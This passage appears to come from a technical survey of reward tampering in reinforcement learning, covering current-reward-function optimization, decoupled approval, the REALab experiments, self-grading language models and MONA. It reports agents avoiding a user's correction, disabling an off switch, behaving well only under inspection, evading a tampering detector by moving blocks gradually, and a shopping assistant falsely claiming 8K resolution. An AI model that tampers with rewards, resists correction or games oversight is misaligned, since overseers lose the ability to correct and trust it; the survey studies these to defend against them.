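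A TI-ignoring agent follows the simpler algorithm in the numbered list. It plans as if all its later actions would serve Θₖ, even though they will serve whatever function is in force by then. The idea comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. No path runs from the next reward function to the rewards in the agent's plan, so the agent has no reason to prevent or cause a change to that function.

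### What each version does in the gridworld

The initial reward function in the gridworld gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, the opposite of what the designer intends. The table compares the three courses of action by the reward per step that the agent will actually receive and the reward per step that the initial function would give.

| Course | Reward received | Scored by the initial function |
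|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and gather two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Accept the correction and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Flip the diamond parameter, so that both are +1, and gather everything | 3 | 1 |

The standard agent chooses its actions using the first column of numbers, so it flips the diamond parameter. Under the initial function, the diamond in the goal area would cancel out one of the rocks, leaving a reward of 2 − 1 = 1 per step. An agent that plans with the initial function gains nothing from rewriting it.

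The TI-considering agent therefore leaves the parameter tiles alone. But it predicts that if it meets the user, it will spend the rest of the episode gathering a diamond, which the initial function scores at −1, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. Avoiding the user is itself reward function tampering. This agent scores −2 per step under the intended reward function, while the standard agent, which flipped the diamond parameter, scores −1 because it brings in the diamond.

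The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks. It starts beside a wall and directly above the user's tile, so the shortest way to the rocks crosses that tile. The agent doesn't expect meeting the user to affect its later actions, so it has no reason to make a detour. The user corrects the parameters, and from the next step on, the agent plans with the corrected reward function and gathers the diamond. It scores 1 per step under the intended reward function.

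This good result depends partly on where the user stands. If the user's tile were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks until the user came to it. If a parameter tile lay on the shortest route, the agent would step on it just as readily and flip the parameter by accident.

Everitt and Hutter say the choice between the versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The 2016 paper mentions a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. An agent that ignores changes to itself would not plan to avoid such an accident. The same paper warns that a realistic agent may resist correction and may turn itself into an agent that no longer explores or learns its utility function, because exploring usually lowers expected utility and learning could replace the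 utility function by which the agent now judges everything.

### Three assumptions

The claims about both versions rest on arrows that Everitt and Hutter left out of their diagrams. They state these omissions as assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means | A case where it fails | Which version needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Others can read the function, so the agent changes it to convince them that it will cooperate | Both |
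| State-based | The reward for a step depends on the state of the world at that step, not on which reward function is then in force | The function pays a bonus for each step on which nobody has changed it | Both |
| Uninformative | The reward functions tell the agent nothing about how the world will develop | The user's reaction to a change reveals something useful, so the agent makes changes to provoke reactions | TI-considering only |

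If the reward function is private and state-based, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal of influencing it. If all three assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent's only instrumental goal for its reward function may be to preserve it. Preserving it here means ensuring that everything optimal under the next function is also optimal under the current one, so the agent would have no incentive to stop someone from doubling every reward.

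A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need the third assumption, because it plans as if it would never observe the later reward functions and so expects to learn nothing from them.

Designers can easily create the table's case for the state-based assumption by accident. Suppose the gridworld's designers, hoping to discourage tampering, add a bonus of 5 for each step on which the parameters still have their initial values. This bonus would restore the incentive to resist correction. Even the TI-ignoring agent would walk around the user, because by its current reward function it would lose 5 per step after a correction.

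Privacy may be the hardest of the three to guarantee. Designers often want to inspect a reward function to decide whether to trust an agent or shut it down. Once they act on what they find, the function affects the world directly, and the agent may gain by making it look reassuring. Everitt and Hutter accept that real systems may not fully satisfy their assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how badly each assumption fails and what the consequences are.

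### Which standard algorithms ignore changes

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the closely related question of how common learning algorithms respond when the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose, for instance because a supervisor stepped in or the agent has damaged itself. An agent can either plan around such changes or ignore them, much as it can with changes to its reward function.

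The answer depends on a small detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking each action in each state. After each step they move the estimate toward

reward + γ × Q(next state, next action),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The algorithms differ in which next action they put into this formula. Langlois and Everitt ran them on two gridworlds adapted from the suite of Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its actions are random and it has trouble reaching its goal.

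| Algorithm | Next action used in learning | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that actually occurs | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | None: it compares the total reward of whole policies | yes | no |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn as if nothing will interfere with the next action. Langlois and Everitt proved that, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, both converge on the policy that would be optimal without any interference. They therefore ignore both the off switch and the effects of drunkenness. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies take the interference into account, so they avoid the whisky but also disable the switch. Each pair of algorithms behaves well in one gridworld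 and badly in the other for the same reason, as with the two versions of current-reward-function optimization.

Leike and colleagues had suspected that the relevant difference was between on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy algorithms, which can learn about a different one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

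A third environment brought out differences among the algorithms that do respond. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and both have the same flaw that it can exploit for extra reward. An honest job earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation. If it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs:

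- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and were stopped.
- Empirical Sarsa predicted that the supervisor would stop it in reality, so it stayed in the simulation and exploited the flaw there.
- Evolution strategies did the task honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the most.

Langlois and Everitt consider the first result arguably the best, because the agents fail openly, which reveals the flaw to the supervisor. The last policy behaves well only when the supervisor is testing it, so it passes inspection.

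A designer can sometimes get the good behavior in both gridworlds by having the algorithm record the action the agent chose, instead of the one that occurred, for whisky but not for interruptions. Q-learning then treats the effects of whisky as part of the environment and learns to avoid drinking. The method requires the interference to depend only on the current state and the policy's choice there, so it would not cover a supervisor who tests the whole policy.

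Everitt and Hutter take these results to suggest that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring and that some variants of Sarsa may be TI-considering. This is an argument by analogy, since the experiments changed the agents' actions and not their reward functions. Using Q-learning also doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because an ordinary Q-learning agent still learns from the rewards it receives. If rewriting the reward function raises those rewards, the agent will learn to rewrite it.

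### A test with neural networks

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds the idea into standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from stored experience. The method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent. It trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without, and predicts how each would behave. It then scores the predicted behavior with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. To save time, it runs this check only when the reward differs from what the agent expected.

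The tests of the method used four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In the tested version of Rocks and Diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to +10, although the intended reward still favors diamonds. The ordinary algorithms learned to exploit flaws like this one. The agents with the check never received the true reward, but they performed about as well as agents trained on it.

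The agents needed some experience without hacking before the main training, so the researchers provided it. For the gridworlds, they collected it in a safe copy of the environment, which in Rocks and Diamonds had no switch. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough, because they rarely set off the flaw. In a gridworld where the researchers varied the amount of this early training, 300 steps protected every run, but an agent with none did no better than the ordinary algorithm.

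A simpler method, which froze the estimate of reward after early training and used no check, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen estimate contained errors, and in one of those tasks the agent went back to hacking. Much of the benefit seems to come from judging new behavior by an early, uncorrupted estimate of reward. The check adds protection where that estimate is imperfect, but it made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

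Opryshko and colleagues also proved that if the agent's estimate of a policy's total reward is always within ε of the intended total, the method rejects any experience that would lower the intended total by more than 2ε. This guarantee is useful only if the estimate is accurate, so the agent must already know roughly what the designer wants.

The method is TI-considering in the terms used above, because it predicts how a change will affect the agent's later behavior and judges the result by the agent's current values. It should therefore share that version's weakness. If the early estimates are wrong, the method may treat a user's correction like any other experience that leads the agent away from its current values, and discard it. Opryshko and colleagues warn that badly calibrated early estimates can entrench bad preferences.

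### Learning an objective the agent cannot influence

Neither version of current-reward-function optimization makes an agent plan to find out what the user really wants. An agent that learns its objective could do so, but it might also steer the learning toward an objective that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) works out when some kinds of agent have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Later work by Armstrong and others calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function that the process is expected to arrive at. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways to build such a process.

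A direct learning agent maximizes the intended reward function Θ\*. It doesn't know what Θ\* is, so it starts with a probability for each possible reward function and treats whatever the user says or does as evidence. It cannot tamper with Θ\*, because Θ\* is a fact about what the user wants rather than a file stored on a computer.

Suppose the agent in the gridworld thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. If it gathers two rocks without asking, its expected score is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0 per step, and gathering the diamond also comes to 0. If it visits the user first, it will gather two rocks for a score of 2 or one diamond for a score of 1, depending on the answer. That averages 1.5, so it goes to the user as soon as it can. It gains nothing from asking the fool who always answers "rock", because that answer doesn't depend on what the user wants and so wouldn't change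 the agent's probabilities.

To plan correctly, the agent has to consider what it would learn in each possible future and score that future with the beliefs it would have by the end. Everitt and Hutter point out that an easy mistake is to plan with a best guess based on the evidence so far. This produces a TI-ignoring agent, which would see no point in asking.

The main drawback of direct learning is that a designer must specify how the user's behavior depends on what the user wants. The agent can't learn this from data alone, because it never observes Θ\*. A common assumption is that users usually act to further their goals, but it doesn't cover data that the agent has tampered with. If the specification is wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative and ignore it.

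The second approach, a counterfactual reward function, removes the need to specify this link by hand. The agent maximizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy from the start. In the gridworld, this safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the function would have come to reward diamonds under the safe policy. It then gathers diamonds whatever the parameters on the board are, so it gains nothing by flipping them or avoiding the user.

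This approach requires the agent to have a model of how users update reward functions that holds in both the actual world and the imagined one. The agent may also ignore corrections that the safe policy would never have prompted. For example, if the agent breaks something while gathering diamonds and the user responds by adding a penalty for breakage, the agent may ignore the penalty because nothing would have broken under the safe policy.

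Direct learning and counterfactual agents can both require a lot of computation, and both have an incentive to get more information. If the private, state-based and uninformative conditions hold in suitably adapted form, a direct learning agent's only instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative about Θ\*, and a counterfactual agent's only instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the imagined one. This incentive is usually welcome because an agent that asks questions is more useful than one that doesn't, but it might also lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. Everitt and Hutter consider the guarantee for a TI-ignoring agent somewhat stronger because it has no such incentive.

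They also suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn its objective in one of these two ways, but when it planned, it would ignore possible changes to the learning process. If the learning started to go wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

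## Decoupled feedback: learning from judgments of actions not taken

Most designs in the last section need an agent that plans by predicting the future. Model-free agents don't predict the future. They become more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Suppose such an agent can press a button that adds 10 to its score. Every score it gets for pressing the button includes the extra 10, so it never gets an accurate rating of that action, however often it presses the button.

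Decoupled feedback avoids this by having the agent choose two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one and asks an overseer to rate the other. It can still press the button, but the extra 10 then goes to whichever action it asked about, so pressing the button earns no special credit and the agent has nothing to gain from it.

### Observing a reward from somewhere else

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) developed an early version of the idea that used states instead of actions. In one example, a household robot steps into the shower, its reward sensor short-circuits, and it starts receiving the maximum reward. An ordinary agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so all the robot's evidence about the shower comes from a sensor that the shower has broken. If the robot could ask someone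 in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower, the short circuit would not affect the answer.

They first proved that no agent can cope with every kind of corruption. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and corruption can turn any reward into any other, then every possible world has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the observed rewards are the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and any gain in one is offset by an equal loss in the other.

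Aiming for the true reward isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues analyzed an agent that maximizes expected true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it. They constructed a set of otherwise easy environments, each with at most two corrupt states, where this agent can do almost as badly as possible.

Observing the same reward from several states can help an agent work out its true value. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which gives false readings, and from both the agent reads a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Both states would have to give false readings for either reward to be wrong, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1. An ordinary agent would read the 0 only in the first state and the 1 only in the second. One of these readings could be false, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

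More generally, suppose at most q states give false readings and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent can then learn every state's true reward if it can observe that reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q states, the correct readings always outnumber the false ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could supply such readings by carefully evaluating situations once the agent is back in the lab.

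Paul Christiano had proposed a related idea in 2014, the approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects an overseer to rate most highly. The overseer considers an action's expected long-term consequences when rating it, just as a chess coach who approves of sacrificing a piece has already thought about the moves that follow. The agent therefore only has to maximize its next rating. The overseer can also rate an action that the agent doesn't take.

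*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned these ideas into practical learning algorithms. The agent gets feedback on actions in its current state rather than in randomly chosen states, so the overseer's effort goes into situations the agent encounters.

### Decision processes with corrupt feedback

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning assumes that feedback reaches the agent intact. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, drop this assumption and define a corrupt-feedback decision process. In state Sₜ, each step goes as follows:

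1. The agent takes an action Aₜ and sends the overseer a query Kₜ.
2. The overseer gives the true feedback, δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The world moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁, which depends on the action.
4. The agent receives c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, δ(Sₜ, Kₜ)), where c is the corruption function.

Corruption is the difference between the feedback given and the feedback the agent receives. It depends on the state the agent enters after acting, so an action can corrupt the feedback that arrives immediately after it.

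The process also has a true reward function, which represents the task. Researchers use it to evaluate the agent, but the agent never sees it. The designer separately chooses the feedback function δ, which might supply rewards, demonstrations or approval.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the model with an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant might get the user hooked on addictive games, because a user who mainly wants to play them is easier to satisfy. The true reward is the user's satisfaction according to the preferences they had before any manipulation. The corruption function describes how far the reported ratings have moved from those preferences.

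Since no agent can handle arbitrary corruption, Uesato and colleagues assume a simple kind. In each state s, corruption adds a fixed amount cₛ to the feedback, whatever the query:

c(s, k, d) = d + cₛ.

The button that adds 10 to every score fits this assumption. An action that raises only its own ratings does not.

### The algorithm and the proof

A policy gives each action a probability, which depends on a set of parameters θ. Policy-gradient methods adjust θ so that actions with good feedback become more likely. In the decoupled version, the algorithm goes like this:

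1. Set the parameters θ to 0.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw an action a from the policy. Separately, draw a query k from the same policy.
4. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′.
5. Receive the overseer's rating of k plus any corruption, d = δ(s, k) + cₛ′.
6. Add α × d × ∇ log π(k | s) to θ, then go back to step 2.

In the last step, π(k | s) is the probability the policy gives to k, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to move θ to make k more likely. α sets the size of the move. The update changes the policy according to the rating of k, and the action a gets no credit or blame. Setting k = a in step 3 would turn this into an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm with coupled feedback, where the agent always asks about the action it takes.

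The proof that corruption cancels is short. Apart from the factor α, the average update in state s is

E[(δ(s, k) + cₛ′) ∇ log π(k | s)].

This is the sum of a part with the true rating and a part with the corruption. The corruption depends on the new state, which depends on a but not on k. Since the agent draws a and k independently, the average of the product in the second part equals the product of the averages:

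E[cₛ′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The second factor, the average of ∇ log π(k | s), is always zero. The average is the sum over all queries of π(k | s) times ∇ log π(k | s). Each product equals ∇π(k | s), and these gradients sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Only the part with the true rating is left, so the average update is the same as it would be without corruption.

A bonus added equally to every query cannot make them all more likely. With coupled feedback, the corruption depends on the rated action, so the two averages can no longer be taken separately.

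The overseer doesn't need to know that tampering is possible, whereas a method that penalizes tampering works only if someone recognizes it. The result covers the average update at each step. It doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained this way will reach the best policy, and ordinary policy gradients don't guarantee that either.

### A good action and a tampering action

Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The true approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the tampering action. Taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever feedback follows.

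With coupled feedback, the good action gets a rating of 1 and the tampering action gets 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

Let p be the probability that the agent tampers on a given step. With decoupled feedback, the rating includes the extra 10 with probability p, whichever action the agent asks about. The average rating is therefore 1 + 10p for the good action and 10p for the tampering action, so the good action is rated higher by 1 on average, however often the agent tampers.

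If a single parameter sets the log-odds of tampering, its average update is α × p(1 − p) times the difference between the average rating for tampering and the average rating for not tampering. That difference is 9 with coupled feedback and −1 with decoupled feedback, so on average coupled feedback makes tampering more likely, while decoupled feedback makes it less likely.

The corruption still adds noise. When p is 0.5, each rating has an even chance of including the extra 10, so the noise has a standard deviation of 5, while the agent needs to detect a difference of only 1. Averaging 100 ratings of each action would reduce the standard deviation of each average to about 0.5. An agent that often tampers may therefore learn slowly, although the noise shrinks as tampering becomes rarer.

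The cancellation also depends on the corruption affecting all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it can increase feedback specifically for queries about itself. For instance, an assistant might persuade its user that manipulation is good. Suppose, in a variant they did not test, that tampering adds 10 only when the agent has asked about the tampering action. The good action then always gets 1, while the tampering action gets 10p on average.

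| Chance of tampering (p) | Good action, every rating raised | Tampering action, every rating raised | Good action, only tampering's ratings raised | Tampering action, only its ratings raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

In the variant, tampering gets the higher rating when p exceeds 0.1. Training then makes tampering more common, which raises its ratings further. If p is below 0.1, training makes tampering rarer.

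An access restriction that blocks only some tampering can therefore be useful here. Suppose the agent tries to tamper on 20% of steps and the restriction stops three quarters of the attempts. Corruption then happens on 5% of steps, so the tampering action averages 0.5 against 1 for the good action, and training favors the good action. With coupled feedback, the same restriction would fail, because a quarter of the attempts would still earn 10, for an average of 2.5. If the agent initially tried to tamper on half of all steps, 12.5% of steps would be corrupt, and training would favor tampering even with decoupled feedback.

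Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could hold for self-aggrandizing actions if the agent is unlikely enough to choose them, but they leave the proof to future work.

### How a changing policy links the two choices

Q-learning, in which the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, needs more care. In the decoupled version, the agent moves its estimate for the query k slightly toward the rating it receives. This update has no term for later reward because approval already accounts for the future.

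At any one step, the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, but both depend on a policy that changes during training. In periods when the agent prefers tampering, it both tampers and asks about tampering often. Most of the ratings it receives for tampering therefore come from periods with inflated feedback, while most of its ratings for the good action come from periods with honest feedback. The policy is a confounder, a common cause that correlates the taken action with the query even though neither affects the other.

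Suppose the agent in the two-action example chooses its preferred action 90% of the time and initially prefers tampering. Ratings average 9 for tampering and 10 for the good action. The agent rarely asks about the good action, so its estimate for that action rises slowly. When the estimate passes 9, the agent switches its preference. It now tampers on only 10% of steps, and ratings of the good action average 2. The agent asks about the good action nearly all the time, so its estimate for that action falls quickly. The estimate for tampering is still near 9 because the agent has hardly updated it, so the agent goes back to tampering. Uesato and colleagues saw this pattern of slow rises and sudden drops in their experiments.

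Their correction divides the size of each update by the probability of asking about that action. An action with a 10% probability gets updates nine times as large as one with a 90% probability. Each period, inflated or honest, then counts equally toward both estimates. With this correction and a step size that shrinks over time, they proved that the difference between the two estimates converges to the difference in true approval. Policy gradients need no separate correction because their update already includes this division: ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s).

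They ran each version of Q-learning 100 times with random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the agent preferred the good action on more than 80% of steps:

| Version of Q-learning | Runs in which the good action prevailed |
|---|---|
| Decoupled, with the correction | 98% |
| Decoupled, without the correction | 15% |
| Coupled | 0% |

For policy gradients, the figures were 95% with decoupled feedback and 0% with coupled feedback. In the decoupled runs that failed, the agent started with such a strong preference for tampering that it never explored enough to learn otherwise.

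Q-learning without the correction often succeeded when the starting estimates made tampering unlikely. Uesato and colleagues point out that checks against tampering in the training environment could produce such estimates.

Both decoupled versions of Q-learning receive feedback from the same function, and a query cannot affect the corruption in either. Yet they learn opposite behavior in most runs. A designer therefore has to examine the learning rule as well as the feedback to tell whether an agent has an incentive to tamper.

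The result for policy gradients also held when Uesato and colleagues tested it in 1,000 random environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the true reward that the agent supplying the approval could earn. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in every environment, while coupled ones succeeded in 35%.

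### The REALab experiment

REALab, built by researchers at DeepMind, is a simulated 3D world in which feedback has a physical form. It stores each number as the distance between two blocks, which together are called a register. To send the agent a reward of 3, the simulation moves one block to the position that represents 3. The agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object, and this changes the number it receives. Moving one of the blocks corrupts the feedback only until the simulation writes the next number, while moving the other corrupts all later feedback in the episode.

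In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and received feedback ever differed by more than 10.

The researchers used a trained agent instead of people to rate actions. They first trained this agent on the true reward, with no register in between, and used its estimates of each action's long-term value as the approval signal. They did not design these estimates to penalize tampering. The other agents then trained for up to about 100 million steps, except the standard agents, which trained for longer.

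| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
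| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent trained on the true reward had no reason to tamper, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that figure. Decoupled Q-learning stayed somewhat above it, possibly because the correction works less well with a neural network.

Much of the reduction in tampering came from switching from standard training to coupled approval, which cut it from 78% to 18–26%. Decoupling then brought it down to 6–12%. An agent with coupled approval maximizes only its next rating, so it doesn't look for registers. It gathers apples until it comes across a register, throws the blocks to get a high rating, and goes back to gathering apples. The comparison also favored the approval agents, because their feedback came from an agent that had already mastered the task.

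In a second task, the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The approval signal came from another agent, trained with a penalty for tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, but every approval agent tampered in only 1–3%, with or without decoupling. Coupled approval may be enough if the overseer already disapproves of tampering or the agent rarely gets a chance to tamper.

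The experiments also included agents that learn by copying a demonstrator. These did well when the demonstrations arrived intact, but when they came through a register, one agent's return fell to about half and another's to about a quarter. The register stored each demonstrated action as a number, and adding 2 to that number turns it into a different action, whereas adding 2 to every approval rating leaves the order of the ratings unchanged.

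### The detector that the agent evaded

The tampering detector was a neural network that Uesato and colleagues trained on labeled examples of tampering and normal behavior. It lowered the reward in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 0.5.

The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen in training. It also worked as a training signal for an agent with access to the true reward, cutting accidental tampering from 6% to 2% without ending any episodes early.

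A standard agent trained against the detector still learned to evade it. The agent turned back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time instead of moving one straight into position. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector's cutoff. The penalty left the incentive to tamper in place, so the agent could still benefit from exploiting any gap in detection.

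Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with decoupled approval. The detector would discourage the tampering it catches, and decoupling would keep the agent from benefiting from the tampering it misses. Designers can also use a detector to decide whether to release an agent, but an agent trained against the same detector may have learned to evade it.

### What researchers have tried with language models

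No published experiment appears to have tested decoupled approval itself in a language model. The closest is in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), which trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment classification, arithmetic and summarization. In one condition, each model's reward was the grade it gave its own answer. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

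When its own grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon graded its summaries at about 0.95 out of 1. Their measured quality was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. Self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so some overconfidence remained even without an incentive to inflate them.

Africa and Ting use "decoupling" to mean separating the grade from the reward. Their remedy removes the model's control over its reward, much as an access restriction does. Unlike decoupled approval, it doesn't use ratings of answers the model didn't give.

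In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models on approval of one step at a time. This approval was for the step the model took, so the feedback was not decoupled. They note that the model still has an incentive to manipulate the source of approval.

In principle, a coding agent could use decoupled approval by sampling two commands, running the first and asking an overseer to rate the second. If the first command altered the overseer's scores, it would affect the second command's rating rather than its own. But the overseer would have to judge the second command by reading it, because running it as a test would mean taking the action, and the command could then corrupt its own rating. Decoupling is therefore a poor fit for graders that run an agent's code.

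Text raises a further problem because an overseer has to read a reply to rate it, so a misleading reply can get a higher rating even if the agent never sends it. Decoupling protects an action's rating from the effects of carrying out the action, but not from the effects of describing it. In the two-action example, a misleading description would be like giving the tampering action its extra 10 every time the agent asks about it, however small p is.

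### The cost and accuracy of approval

People could not supply approval at the scale of the REALab experiment, where agents trained for about 100 million steps. But agents may not need that much, since Uesato and colleagues mention other approval-based agents that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

Decoupling makes each rating harder to give. An overseer can watch the result of an action the agent took, but has to imagine the result of one it didn't take. Larger actions are easier to rate. Many people could say whether a robot should go to the kitchen, but few could say whether it should apply slightly more current to one motor. However, one large action could contain a sequence of smaller steps that ends in tampering. Uesato and colleagues see this as a reason to use decoupling, because an agent could then tamper in a single action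 without setting anything up in advance.

Their guarantees also assume that approval is accurate, meaning that the best-rated action in each state leads to the best results. If the overseer honestly but wrongly approves of a tampering action, the agent will learn to take it. Decoupling removes only the corruption that happens after the overseer forms a judgment. An agent that follows approval also gives up good actions whose value the overseer can't see.

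Even an expert overseer can misjudge an action by assuming the agent is more skilled than it is. A risky chess sacrifice, for example, may be excellent if the agent follows it up perfectly and disastrous if it doesn't. The rating should reflect what this particular agent is likely to do next, which changes during training. The approval signal in REALab did not adjust for this because it came from a fixed network that had learned how valuable each action is when a skilled agent follows it up.

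In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model can influence the overseer's predictions. They trained language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customer. When the customer rated the service right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases to the customer fell below zero. One assistant learned to say that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

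Liang and colleagues then had a model simulate what would happen after the purchase and showed the customer the result before asking for a rating. The value of the purchases now rose along with satisfaction. The simulation can exclude the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains less by exaggerating. A simulation also doesn't require anyone to have bought the television, so it could in principle show an overseer the likely results of actions an agent never took.

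## Myopic training with approval: no reward for setting up later tampering

In REALab, approval reduced tampering even without decoupling, because the agents maximized only their next rating. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) applies the same idea to training language models. It trains each action on its own reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. Later outcomes don't affect the action's training signal.

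Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MONA to prevent plans in which an early step earns little reward by itself but makes later reward easier to get. Much reward tampering has this form, since the agent first interferes with the reward process and then collects the reward. The researchers don't expect MONA to stop every kind of reward hacking.

### One step or several

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a coding agent writes a special case for every test it can see. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, the agent might first write tests that are easy to pass, and then write code that does nothing except pass them.

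In a post on the Alignment Forum, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that a designer should gladly exchange multi-step hacks for single-step ones. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation, whereas a long plan can lead to situations no person has seen before. A single action can also do less harm, because the designer decides how much the agent may do in one step. Both claims are assumptions that depend on the step being small. An overseer may find one enormous change to a program harder to judge than ten modest ones.

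### The two objectives

Let aᵢ be the action an agent takes in state sᵢ, and let m be the last step of the episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that maximizes the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵐ⁻ⁱ r(sₘ, aₘ),

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. MONA favors the action that maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward, which is often 0 until the task is finished. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer at the time.

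MONA requires few changes to ordinary reinforcement learning. The training system collects whole episodes as usual, splits them into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update. Many developers already reward individual steps (process supervision), but their algorithms usually maximize the sum of those rewards. The agent can then accept a slightly lower reward now for a higher one later.

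### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues apply the path test for instrumental control incentives to both objectives. Under ordinary training, an action affects the present state and, through it, every later state in the episode. Each state affects a reward that the agent is maximizing, so the agent has an incentive to control all present and later states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count toward the objective for the current action. The only remaining paths run through the present state to the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control only those three.

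This result holds only if no arrow runs from later states to approval. If the overseer waits to see what happened before rating the action, that arrow exists and the incentive can come back.

MONA removes only the reward for using one step to prepare the corruption of a later one. An agent can still gain within a single step by describing a bad action persuasively to the approver, or by corrupting its own rating if one action is enough to do so. Decoupled approval targets the second problem.

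### Tests that the agent writes for itself

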